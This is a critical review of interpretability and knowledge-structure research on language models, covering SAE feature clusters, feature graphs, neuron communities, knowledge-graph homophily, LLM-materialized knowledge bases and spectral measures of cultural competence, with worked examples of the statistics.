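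Simple matching is a poor choice for rare features because it counts every block where neither feature fires as agreement, which gives almost any pair a high score. The overlap coefficient can be high just because one feature is common. If A fired in every block, its overlap with every other feature would be 1. Phi is zero for independent features however common they are, but it still depends on frequency. A is twice as common as B, so their phi could not exceed 0.69 even if B only ever fired alongside A. Features of similar frequency can therefore get stronger links than those of very different frequency.

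Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the resulting graph. With two groups, which they call "lobes", one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another most active on scientific papers. To check what each group did, they ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block. The code-and-mathematics group appeared with all five measures, so it doesn't depend on using a particular one.

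### Do they also point in similar directions?

Li and colleagues formed these groups without using the features' directions, so they could use the directions as a separate test. They clustered the features a second time, using only the cosine similarities between directions, and compared the two sets of groups. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 on average for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the second grouping.

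They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's functional group from its direction. On the fifth of the features held back for testing, it beat a classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

These numbers make it practically certain that the two kinds of relation are connected, but they don't show that the connection is strong. For example, if two ways of dividing 16,384 features into equal halves agree on 64% of the features, where chance would give 50%, the adjusted mutual information is only 0.06. That is still about 950 standard deviations above zero, because the score varies very little by chance with this many features.

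Random directions are also a weak comparison. They contain no information about the model or the text, so almost any regularity in a trained SAE would beat them. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) uses a stronger comparison for its informal-language features, which is 1,000 real features drawn at random from the same SAE. In one layer, the informal-language features were 4.3 times as similar to each other as to the randomly drawn features.

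A better comparison for the whole method would be an SAE trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that such SAEs often score about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, including how easy the features are to describe. They did not test for lobes, but their result means that interpretable features alone don't show that the groups reflect something the model learned.

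There is more direct evidence that features' directions are related to when they fire. Li and colleagues found each feature's nearest neighbours by direction and calculated the phi coefficient for each pair. Close neighbours had higher phi than random pairs, and the difference was larger in layer 12 than in layer 0. SAE training alone does not obviously explain why the layers differ in this way.

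Li and colleagues had less success with finer structure. If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", the four directions form a parallelogram. A first search for such shapes among SAE features found mostly noise. In the model's own layer-0 activations, differences in word length were part of the problem. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", for example, which distorts the shape they form with their capitals. The shapes became much clearer after the researchers used linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractions. But this technique looks for directions that separate labelled groups, so some improvement was inevitable.

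### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues treated the 16,000 directions as a cloud of points and found that the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix fell off roughly as a power law. The slope was −0.47 in layer 12, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. The hundredth eigenvalue is 11% of the first at a slope of −0.47, compared with 32% at −0.25, so the directions in the middle of the model are concentrated in fewer dimensions.

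Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information. But the power law was much weaker in the model's raw activations than in the SAE's directions, so the SAE may be partly responsible for it. A steep slope also doesn't show that the features form groups, because the power law describes covariance eigenvalues.

Another of the paper's measures, "clustering entropy", is meant to show clustering more directly. It equals H_gauss − H, where H is the entropy of the cloud, a measure of how spread out it is, and H_gauss is the entropy of a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance. Clustering lowers H, so a more clustered cloud should have a higher clustering entropy. But the paper supports its claim that the cloud is especially clustered in the middle layers by citing "reduced clustering entropy" there, which means less clustering by the paper's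 own definition.

This could be a labelling mistake. If the reported values are really H, a low value in the middle layers would fit the conclusion better, although a cloud can also have low entropy just because it is small. The published formula for H_gauss also mistakenly adds the logarithms of the covariance eigenvalues when it should add half of them. If the code contains the same mistake, differences in the cloud's overall size would affect the trend. The entropy results are therefore not good evidence that features cluster most in the middle layers.

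### Related concepts or a shared topic?

A block of 256 tokens is a paragraph or two of text. Features for integrals and for the word "theorem" could often fire in the same block because both appear in mathematical writing, while features for two synonyms might rarely do so because writers usually choose one of them. Li and colleagues' groups could therefore reflect topics or genres, and the "code and mathematics" group certainly seems to.

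Results from single tokens look very different. In the 2024 post *Compositionality and ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted two features as occurring together only if they fired on the same token. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b, most features were independent, and a small fraction formed clusters. One cluster contained features for "one of", "some of" and "all of", and "many of" activated a mixture of them. Another contained features for different uses of the word "how", and several fired together when the meaning was ambiguous.

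Clarke and colleagues' results differ from Li and colleagues' partly because of the method. Clarke and colleagues removed weak edges until no cluster had more than 200 features, which ruled out anything as large as a lobe. But they also compared the raw counts of how often pairs of features fired together with the counts expected if the features were independent. Many pairs fired together less often than expected. Some fired together more often, but these became less common as the SAE got larger.

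The geometry can also change with the size of the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 features for words beginning with "a" and particular second letters. Their median cosine similarity was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072, so the cluster had almost disappeared. The larger SAE also let twice as many features fire at once, which may explain some of the change.

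One possible reason, described in *Feature Hedging* (2025), is that an SAE with too few features to represent everything separately can reduce its error by mixing part of one concept into the direction for another that often appears with it. This could make features that fire together point in similar directions even if the model itself keeps the two concepts apart. The design of the SAE also matters. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard SAEs have a strong bias towards directions at right angles to each other, whereas a different design, MP-SAE, produces many more closely aligned features.

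Clusters can also appear without a language model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a simple autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. It had no access to word order and didn't predict text. When it compressed each list into 200 numbers, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers, but returned when training also penalised large weights. Clear semantic clusters may therefore reflect little more than which words occur together.

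### A feature graph of a biology textbook

If broad lobes mostly separate kinds of document, a natural next step is to study one subject at a time. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) did this for biology in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, using SAEs with about 65,000 features each for layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma 2 model. Before drawing the graph, they had to remove the many features that track punctuation, formatting or general textbook language.

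The researchers ran the model on three textbooks, covering biology, history and geology. They kept features that fired often enough in the biology book and ranked them by how specific they were to that book and how concentrated they were in particular parts of it. This gave a shortlist of 30,000. An automated judge then received each shortlisted feature's description and example sentences from all three books. It decided whether the concept was visible in the examples, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it fitted biology better than the other subjects.

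Winnicki and colleagues used the features that passed as the nodes of two graphs. In the first, a feature counts as present in a sentence if it exceeds its threshold on at least one token, and Jaccard similarity determines the edge weights. They built versions of this graph for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, and kept only each feature's strongest edges.

The second graph has directed edges from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE except that it predicts the update from one layer to the next. Each of its hidden units reads from one direction and writes to another. For an edge from feature a to feature b, a unit's evidence on a given token is the product of three numbers: how well a's direction matches the one the unit reads from, how active the unit is, and how well the direction it writes to matches b's. If these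 are 0.5, 4 and 0.3, the evidence is 0.6. The evidence is zero if either feature is inactive. The weight of the edge is the sum of the evidence over all units and all tokens in a sentence.

This is more informative than a correlation because it identifies a route by which one feature could affect another. Winnicki and colleagues note that it does not establish a unique causal structure in the model, and they did not switch off features to see what would change.

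The graph's edges also had automated labels. One edge joined a feature described as "yellow" to one for national parks. The two features fired together mostly in sentences about Yellowstone, so the link came from the place name, not the colour. The features' names alone would have been misleading here.

Winnicki and colleagues compared the first graph with the textbook's organisation. In the sentence version, 87% of the total edge weight joined features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. The figure was 81% for paragraphs, 58% for subchapters and 23% for chapters. The decline makes sense because two features can appear in the same long chapter without having much to do with each other. Features for different parts of the respiratory system chapter also occupied different but overlapping areas of the graph.

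This test is easier to pass than it looks, because a feature's chapter and its edges both depend on where it fires. A feature that fires only in the chapter on inheritance can't share a sentence with one that fires only in the chapter on hormones. The filter favours features concentrated in one part of the book, which makes such features more common, and Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that chapter information enters at this stage. A graph of the textbook's ordinary words might recover the chapters just as well, so comparing the two graphs would show whether the model's features add anything.

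### How many groups are there?

Other studies have found very different numbers of groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found 814 groups of at least four features. It weighted each pair of features by how much the firing of one reveals about the firing of the other, kept the 1% of pairs with the highest weights, and used the Leiden algorithm to find densely linked groups.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted features into 270 groups with similar responses across a large set of tasks. They tried between 10 and 300 groups and chose the number with the best combined score, so a wider search might have given a higher number. The texts that most strongly activated features had an average similarity of 0.638 for features in the same group and 0.433 for features in different groups. Some difference is expected, since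 features that respond to the same tasks tend to have similar top texts. More surprisingly, the groups partly matched across three models, including one from a different developer.

Groups that span several layers can also contain the same feature more than once. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) linked features in different layers and found some groups of features with similar meanings, and others that consisted of a single feature the model had passed from layer to layer. Counting the features in the second kind of group would exaggerate how many related concepts it contains.

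The clusters also depend on how similarity is defined. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a small graph for each GPT-2 feature from the tokens that appear near its strongest activations, then groups features whose graphs have similar shapes. This produced families for punctuation, languages and scripts, and code-like templates, which clustering by cosine similarity had missed.

### Groups that change the model's answers

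In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked groups of features by changing the model's activity. They built graphs from a few prompts to Gemma 2 2B, such as a question about the capital of China. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The graphs then split into separate pieces, and changing the activity of a few of these pieces had a large effect on the answer.

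The main piece of the graph for China was the same in questions about its capital and its currency. When Deng and colleagues switched it off and boosted the piece for Nigeria, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. Such substitutions worked in 96% of tests on facts about countries and 75% of translations, but only 48% of tasks like giving a verb's past tense. For translations and verbs, they had to combine several pieces to represent one concept. The features' automated descriptions often didn't help identify the concepts either. For example, none of the pieces from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

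Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, built a graph of the model's own neurons, the individual units in its layers, without using SAEs. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. The graph strongly linked two neurons if they were influential on the same prompts much more often than expected from how often each was influential on its own. The Leiden algorithm then found thousands of communities.

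One of these has six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed all the others of this type in the same six layers, the divergence was only 0.053.

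A community of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Most of the communities that Shilov and colleagues describe perform specific tasks, such as closing a parenthesis, copying a name from earlier in the text or multiplying numbers, and would be hard to place in a domain like tools or food.

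## Is a model's factual knowledge concentrated in connected regions?

A model that gives many correct facts about one entity, such as a country or a company, also tends to give many about the entities linked to it. But the effect looks modest, and some of it comes from how researchers measure it. The main evidence comes from testing models on knowledge graphs that people compiled. Other researchers build the graph from facts the model produces, which avoids choosing the facts in advance but has other problems.

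### Testing a model on a knowledge graph

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Sahu and colleagues give each entity a knowledgeability score, which is the share of its triples that the model classifies as true. To find out whether linked entities have similar scores, they take the absolute difference between an entity's score and each neighbour's. The entity's homophily is 1 minus the mean of these differences.

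For example, suppose an entity has a knowledgeability of 0.8 and its three neighbours have 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.27, so the entity's homophily is 0.73.

Sahu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now far behind the best models. Three of the five knowledge graphs (T-Rex, WD50K and CoDEx-S) contain general facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. The other two cover biomedicine (PharmKG) and US politics (MVPKG).

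In all five graphs, the most common homophily values were around 0.8. For most combinations of model and graph, average homophily was above 0.74, the value for Citeseer, a network of research papers often used as an example of high homophily. One part of T-Rex contained countries, nearly all with high knowledgeability, and another contained historical football players and events with lower scores.

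### How much homophily would chance produce?

The comparison with Citeseer is misleading because the two numbers measure different things. Citeseer sorts papers into six subjects, and its homophily is the share of links that join papers on the same subject. If the subjects were equally common, random pairs would match only 17% of the time. Knowledgeability is a number between 0 and 1, and random pairs of such numbers are often fairly close. How close depends on how the scores are spread:

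| Spread of scores | Expected homophily of random pairs |
|---|---|
| A third each at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.56 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% at 1 and 10% at 0 | 0.82 |
| Even from 0.6 to 1 | 0.87 |

A homophily of 0.8 could therefore be well above chance or slightly below it, so it needs to be compared with a random baseline. Sahu and colleagues calculated one by replacing each entity's neighbours with the same number of entities drawn at random from the whole graph, and repeating this 100 times. Real neighbours had more similar scores than random ones in every graph (p < 0.01). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with thousands of entities even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

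The scoring method can also produce a difference by itself. A fact linking two entities counts towards both of their scores, which makes the scores more similar. Suppose that two entities have two facts each, and the model accepts each fact independently with a probability of 50%, so its knowledge has no pattern. Their expected homophily is 0.63 if they share no facts and 0.75 if one fact links them. The effect is smaller for entities with many facts, and leaving the linking fact out of both scores would remove it.

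Another problem is that real neighbours are more likely than random entities to be hubs, because hubs have many links. Suppose a model accepts 70% of facts at random. A hub with hundreds of facts will score close to 0.7, while an entity with two facts can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Even without any shared facts, the two-fact entity has an expected homophily of 0.71 if its neighbours are hubs, and 0.67 if they are other two-fact entities. Sahu and colleagues' "degree-matched" baseline matches the number of neighbours but not how many links those neighbours have. A baseline that preserves every node's degree would be fairer.

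All the test statements are also true, so a model that always answered "True" would have perfect knowledgeability and perfect homophily. The random baseline would be perfect too, so comparing the model's homophily with it guards against this bias. The comparison wouldn't help if a model accepted some kinds of statement more readily than others, such as statements about people's jobs over statements about genes. Linked entities often appear in the same kinds of statement, so their scores would be similar even if the model knew none of the facts. Adding false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Spain", would help separate knowledge from a readiness to agree.

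Sahu and colleagues tested whether the scores are stable by deleting half of each graph's triples and recalculating. The new scores had correlations of 0.80–0.88 with the originals. Much of this correlation is expected because the new scores reuse half of the original answers. Even if the model accepted facts at random, the correlation would be about 0.71. The observed correlations are higher, which suggests that models do know some entities better than others.

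### Predicting what a model doesn't know

If linked entities have similar scores, researchers should be able to test a model on a few entities and predict its scores on the rest. Sahu and colleagues did this with a graph neural network, which predicts a value for each node using information from its neighbours. Each entity starts with a list of numbers that represents its name. In each layer, the network combines this list with the neighbours' lists and transforms the result. The last layer outputs a predicted knowledgeability score, and training minimises the squared error on the entities already tested.

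*A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports how accurate these predictions are. The simplest predictor received only an arbitrary code for each entity, not its name or the graph. It had no useful information about entities outside its training data, so it could do little better than predict a typical score. Its average error was still only 0.16–0.28, depending on the graph. The best predictor that used the graph had an error of 0.13–0.22. In T-Rex, for example, the error fell from 0.19 to 0.16. Among predictors that already used the entities' names, adding the graph reduced the error by only 0.01–0.03.

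These errors indicate the strength of homophily better than the value of 0.8. Neighbours provide some information about what a model knows, but most of the apparent accuracy comes from the scores being easy to guess.

In the homophily paper, Sahu and colleagues used the predictions to choose training data for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested the model on 800 facts from a budget of 4,000, trained the network on the results, and filled the rest of the budget with facts about the entities it predicted the model knew least well. On average, the model failed to recognise 61.2% of the facts chosen this way, compared with 57.4% for a predictor that used names but no graph and 54.4% for random selection. The graph helped in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

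The researchers then trained the models on the chosen facts and tested them on other facts. The average share of test facts that the models accepted as true rose from 49.9% to 67.7% with graph-based selection, to 65.6% with selection that didn't use the graph, and to 60.5% with random facts. But the test facts shared no entities with the training facts, so the models are unlikely to have learned many of them from the training. On T-Rex, training on random facts raised Llama's score from 63% to 86%. A more likely explanation is that training on true statements made the models answer "True" more often.

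Sahu and colleagues also used predicted knowledgeability to help answer questions that require a chain of two or three facts. A search program looked for the facts by following links from the entity in the question. It normally ranks links by how similar their wording is to the question. The researchers multiplied this similarity by 1 − αK, where K is the next entity's predicted knowledgeability and α controls the strength of the effect, so that the search favoured facts the model was less likely to know. GPT-3.5 then answered the question using the retrieved facts.

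Averaged over the five graphs, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.8% on two-fact questions and from 19.1% to 19.6% on three-fact questions. The three-fact gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 2,500, which could be luck.

### Is it just popularity?

A model's factual knowledge is probably greatest for the entities that appear most often in its training text, and these entities tend to be linked to each other. France, for example, is linked to Paris, Germany and the European Union. This could produce homophily even if the model learned each fact independently of the others.

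The earlier paper has some evidence that a model's factual knowledge is concentrated in connected regions. Entities with more links had higher knowledgeability, and Sahu and colleagues suggest this is because well-linked entities appear more often in the training text. The relationship was much weaker in T-Rex, perhaps because all of its entities come from Wikipedia, which is common in training text. Knowledgeability also rose with the clustering coefficient, though only slightly in T-Rex.

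Many entities in the general graphs scored 1, while many in the biomedical and political graphs scored 0. This also fits the popularity explanation, since there is less text about most genes than about most countries. Sahu and colleagues describe homophily as an intrinsic property of how models organise knowledge. To show that, researchers would need to compare equally popular entities and see whether linked ones still have more similar scores.

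### Graphs made from a model's own facts

Testing a model against an existing knowledge graph can reveal only knowledge that someone thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this problem "availability bias" in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. To avoid it, they built a graph, GPTKB, from facts that GPT-4o-mini produced.

The researchers started with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model to list all its facts about him as triples. They then used the model to identify the named entities in its answers, such as MIT, and prompted it for facts about each of those in turn. This process reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three, and the researchers stopped it at a depth of ten.

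Researchers have since built two more large versions:

| Version | Model | Entities | Triples | Sampled triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 93% |

In each case, a language model judged the triples using web search results. The judging methods differed, so the last column is only a rough measure of progress. In the first version, the judge also called 61% of the triples plausible but unconfirmed.

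These graphs give mixed evidence about whether knowledge fades outside the best-known regions. In the first version, the share of entities that the judge could verify fell with distance from the starting point, to about 70% at a depth of ten. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy in v1.5 stayed roughly level with distance, even though fewer of the distant entities appeared in Wikidata. Accuracy also varied little by subject, from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations.

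This is compatible with the finding that models know more about entities with many links. Here the model chose which facts to give, and the prompt allowed it to give just a few, or none, for an obscure entity. The facts it gives can therefore be equally accurate in every region even if it knows far fewer of them in some.

Ghosh and colleagues found that the clearest separate regions were based on language. About 91.5% of the content was in English, as expected with English prompts. Paths through the graph that left English for another language returned only 22.6% of the time, and less than 10% of the time from Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the model's non-English knowledge forms separate, densely linked clusters.

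But v1.5 identifies entities by their names, so a city's English and Japanese names can be two different nodes. Some of the separation may therefore come from failing to merge them. Merging different entities that share a name can also join regions that should be separate. For example, if the city of Munich and the film *Munich* become one node, that node creates a false shortcut between German geography and cinema.

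GPTKB 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), is designed to fix both mistakes. It gives each entity a short description and uses a model to check whether each new mention matches an existing entity. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, while separating 132,000 entities that shared a name with another. A version that used only names listed 365 entities as Eurozone members, compared with 30 after disambiguation. The real number is 21.

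The resulting graph has a dense centre and a large fringe. During the first 500,000 explorations, about four out of five entity mentions matched an entity already in the graph, yet 55.6% of all entities appeared only once. Most of these rare entities seem to be real, since human judges could verify 90.5% of a sample of entities missing from Wikidata.

The graph is bound to be connected, because the method finds new entities only by following links from ones it has already found. Its connectedness is therefore not evidence that the model's knowledge forms one connected whole. If the model knew about a group of entities with no links to the rest, the search would miss it. Hu and colleagues argue that the starting point hardly matters, because general knowledge is so densely linked that almost any search soon reaches places like New York. That is reasonable for well-known subjects, but it doesn't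 rule out isolated groups of obscure ones.

The prompt also affects how many links each entity has, because it suggested 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first version, 860,000 entities had 10 triples, 66,000 had 50, and most others were close to one of these numbers. A node's degree in this graph therefore depends partly on the instructions and is not a clean measure of how much the model knows.

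Many of the links run in only one direction. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 8,000 of the 318,000 marriage triples in the first version had a matching triple in the other direction. In v1.5, only 16% did. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing triples, it got only 9 right. This is relevant to the homophily results because Sahu and colleagues count one true-or-false answer towards both entities. A model might recognise the fact when it sees both names, but be able to produce it from only one of them.

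Repeating the search gives a different graph each time. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran it ten times with GPT-4.1-mini on the subject of ancient Babylon. Every run found a similar number of entities, but two runs shared, on average, only a third of their combined entities. Changing the starting point did not change this figure. The overlap score was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata.

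Some of the differences were only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". In other cases, a run missed an entity because it never reached another entity that would have led to it. So a region in one of these graphs may look sparse because the search missed part of what the model knows. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes the facts in such a graph as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. The paper's software lets anyone run the search on a chosen subject, which makes searches easier to repeat. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. The same model produced 51,200 facts about San Francisco in English and 63,900 in Spanish.

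## Does the structure differ between domains as it should?

A graph of countries should have a different structure for different subjects, because many countries have their own currency, for instance, while large groups of countries share the same few religions. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, the ICML 2026 study of 170 countries, uses eigenvalues to test whether models reproduce these differences. The models it tested do organise different domains differently, but not always as people expect, and food is the clearest mismatch.

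### Knowing how much cultures differ

The study builds on the idea that a model can be useful in an unfamiliar culture if it knows how much cultures vary, even if it lacks facts about that particular culture. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) illustrates this with driving. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in the rest, but each country has a single rule. A model that has learned this pattern should be unsure which side people drive on when a question doesn't name a country, and nearly certain when it does.

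Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is the sum of each answer's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one answer is certain, 1 when two answers are equally likely, and 0.92 for the split between right and left.

Saha and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 25 questions of cultural common sense. They asked each question without naming a country, and then again for each of five countries. Naming India or the United States lowered the entropy on 48% of the questions, but naming Iran lowered it on only 24%. The model's accuracy was higher for Iran (44%) than for the United States (36%), so giving the right answer and capturing how much answers vary may be separate abilities. But 25 questions is a small sample, and the test assumes the model's next token will be one of the listed answers,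 which isn't always true.

### From answers to a matrix of countries

For each of the nine domains, the ICML study looks at variation by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of answers for each country. Comparing every country with every other produces a 170 × 170 adjacency matrix, and the researchers calculate its effective rank and spectral gap ratio.

MBZUAI gives no formula for effective rank, an estimate of how many distinct patterns a matrix contains, but the standard definition comes from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank*. Each eigenvalue's share is its value divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the effective rank is e raised to the entropy of these shares, calculated with natural logarithms. (The original definition uses singular values, which equal the eigenvalues if the matrix is symmetric and has no negative ones.) The effective rank is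 1 if a single eigenvalue makes up the whole sum, and 3 if three equal eigenvalues do. Ordinary rank counts every non-zero eigenvalue equally, however small.

The spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. In its simplest form, it is the largest eigenvalue divided by the second-largest.

To see how the two measures work together, take four imaginary countries. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and answers with nothing in common have a similarity of 0:

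| The four countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Ratio | Similar domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Infinite | House numbers |
| Nothing in common | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | Currency |
| Two separate pairs, identical within each pair | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | Religion |
| Similarity of 0.5 between every two countries | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 | Food |

In the last row, the eigenvalues' shares are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 1.07, and e^1.07 is 2.9.

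The last column shows the four types the researchers use to classify domains. House numbers look similar everywhere, so they have few patterns and strong agreement. Currency has many patterns and little agreement. Religion has few patterns, but countries split into blocks. Food has many patterns and strong agreement, because countries eat the same global staples alongside their local dishes.

A high effective rank and a high ratio don't require clusters, although MBZUAI describes the food type as a dense core of countries with smaller clusters around it. In the table, every pair of food countries is equally similar. Suppose the four countries formed two regions, with similarities of 0.8 within a region and 0.35 between regions. The average similarity would stay at 0.5, but the eigenvalues would become 2.5, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratio would fall from 5 to 2.3 and the effective rank from 2.9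 to 2.6, so the regional clusters would make food look more like religion.

Both measures also depend on the number of countries. If every pair of 170 countries had a similarity of 0.5, the effective rank would be about 26 and the ratio would be 171. This doesn't affect comparisons between the nine domains, which all use the same countries. The number of possible answers could be more of a problem, because if the similarities are cosines, the effective rank can't exceed the number of answers on the list. A question with two answers, such as which side of the road people drive on, couldn't have an effective rank above 2.

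### Why food looks like currency

The researchers recruited 80 participants through the survey site Prolific, five from each of 16 world regions, and asked them to rank the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Participants ranked house numbers and convenient foods among the least variable domains, and currency and national dishes among the most variable.

The researchers think all eight models put food in the same type as currency because the models learn each country's food as a stereotyped label and miss what it shares with the food of neighbouring countries.

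Models may well have this weakness, but the survey is not strong evidence for it. People also put national dishes near currency. A ranking by variability can't separate the food type from the currency type, since both have many patterns. The two types differ in how much countries have in common, which the ranking didn't cover. A graph of the dishes that countries share would be a better standard.

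Overconfidence could also make food look like currency. Suppose people in one country eat rice for 50% of breakfasts, bread for 30% and noodles for 20%, while people in another eat bread for 50%, rice for 30% and noodles for 20%. The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.89. If a model ranked the foods correctly for both countries but gave them probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1%, the similarity would be only 0.06, even though its rankings reflected the shared foods. Models do seem to represent regional similarity in some form, since *The Culture Within* found that the hidden activations for countries in the same region were only 72–81% as far apart as those for countries in different regions.

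Eigenvalues don't record which country is at which node, so a model can also get a domain's type right while getting most of the facts wrong. If it assigned every country a different currency at random, it would have the correct structure for currency but almost no correct answers.

### Do larger models do better?

Newer models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) matched people's expectations better than older models did. Size made less difference. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) scored highest, ahead of the 70-billion version, and Gemma's 2-billion and 9-billion versions scored about the same. The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models stop improving with size at around 2 billion parameters.

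That is a lot to conclude from so few models, especially with only nine domains to rank. If the score is a rank correlation, a model that ranks food three places too high but otherwise has the right order still scores 0.90. The correlation between two random orders of nine domains averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so a small difference between two models could easily be noise.

The result for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, is more convincing. Every domain fell into the same type as house numbers, meaning that the model's answers were much the same whichever country the question named, so the measures can at least detect a model that ignores the country.

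The researchers also tested whether models with better structure are more useful. GPT-4o simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them in conversation. An automated judge scored how well the final recipe suited the user and how much effort the model had made to learn about the user first. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models with good structural scores asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse, despite strong results on older tests of factual knowledge, and Aya-8B improved only when instructed to ask about the user's background.

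*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* concludes that its measure is better than existing ones at predicting how well a model serves people from unfamiliar cultures. But the 1,200 conversations involved only six models, so that comparison has only six data points. A rank correlation across six models needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and models from the same family aren't independent. Llama may have done better than Gemma because of some other difference, such as how it was trained to hold a conversation.

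Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They ranked the models much as the judge did, but found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

### Agreement as evidence of knowledge

The ICML framework draws on cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists use to learn about a culture without knowing the right answers in advance. They take agreement between people as evidence of knowledge. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) explains this with questions about tennis. Tennis players should agree with each other more than non-players do, because the players know the answers and the others have to guess.

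In the theory, a person's competence, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. Otherwise they guess from L options. Someone with a competence of 0.7 will get 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 76% of five-option questions right. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, in which case they agree. The rest of the time, they agree with probability 1/L.

This lets us calculate competence from agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86% of true-or-false questions, Ana and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 70%. Removing the lucky matches gives D₁D₂ = 0.72 for Ana and Ben, 0.45 for Ana and Carl, and 0.40 for Ben and Carl. Ana's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, which is 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.45 by 0.9 gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carl. Ana's answers should therefore count the most when we estimate the correct answers.

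With more people, we can put these products in a matrix. If the theory holds, the first eigenvector dominates the matrix and gives each person's competence, up to a scaling factor. A first eigenvalue much larger than the second suggests that the group shares a body of knowledge. The spectral gap ratio is the same test applied to countries.

But the theory assumes that each question has one right answer for everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally competent on every question, and countries don't fit these assumptions well. No currency is the right answer for all countries, so low agreement on that question reflects real differences, not ignorance. The answers also aren't independent, because one model produces all of them. If it applies the same stereotype to 20 countries, they will seem to agree.

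### Agreement within a country

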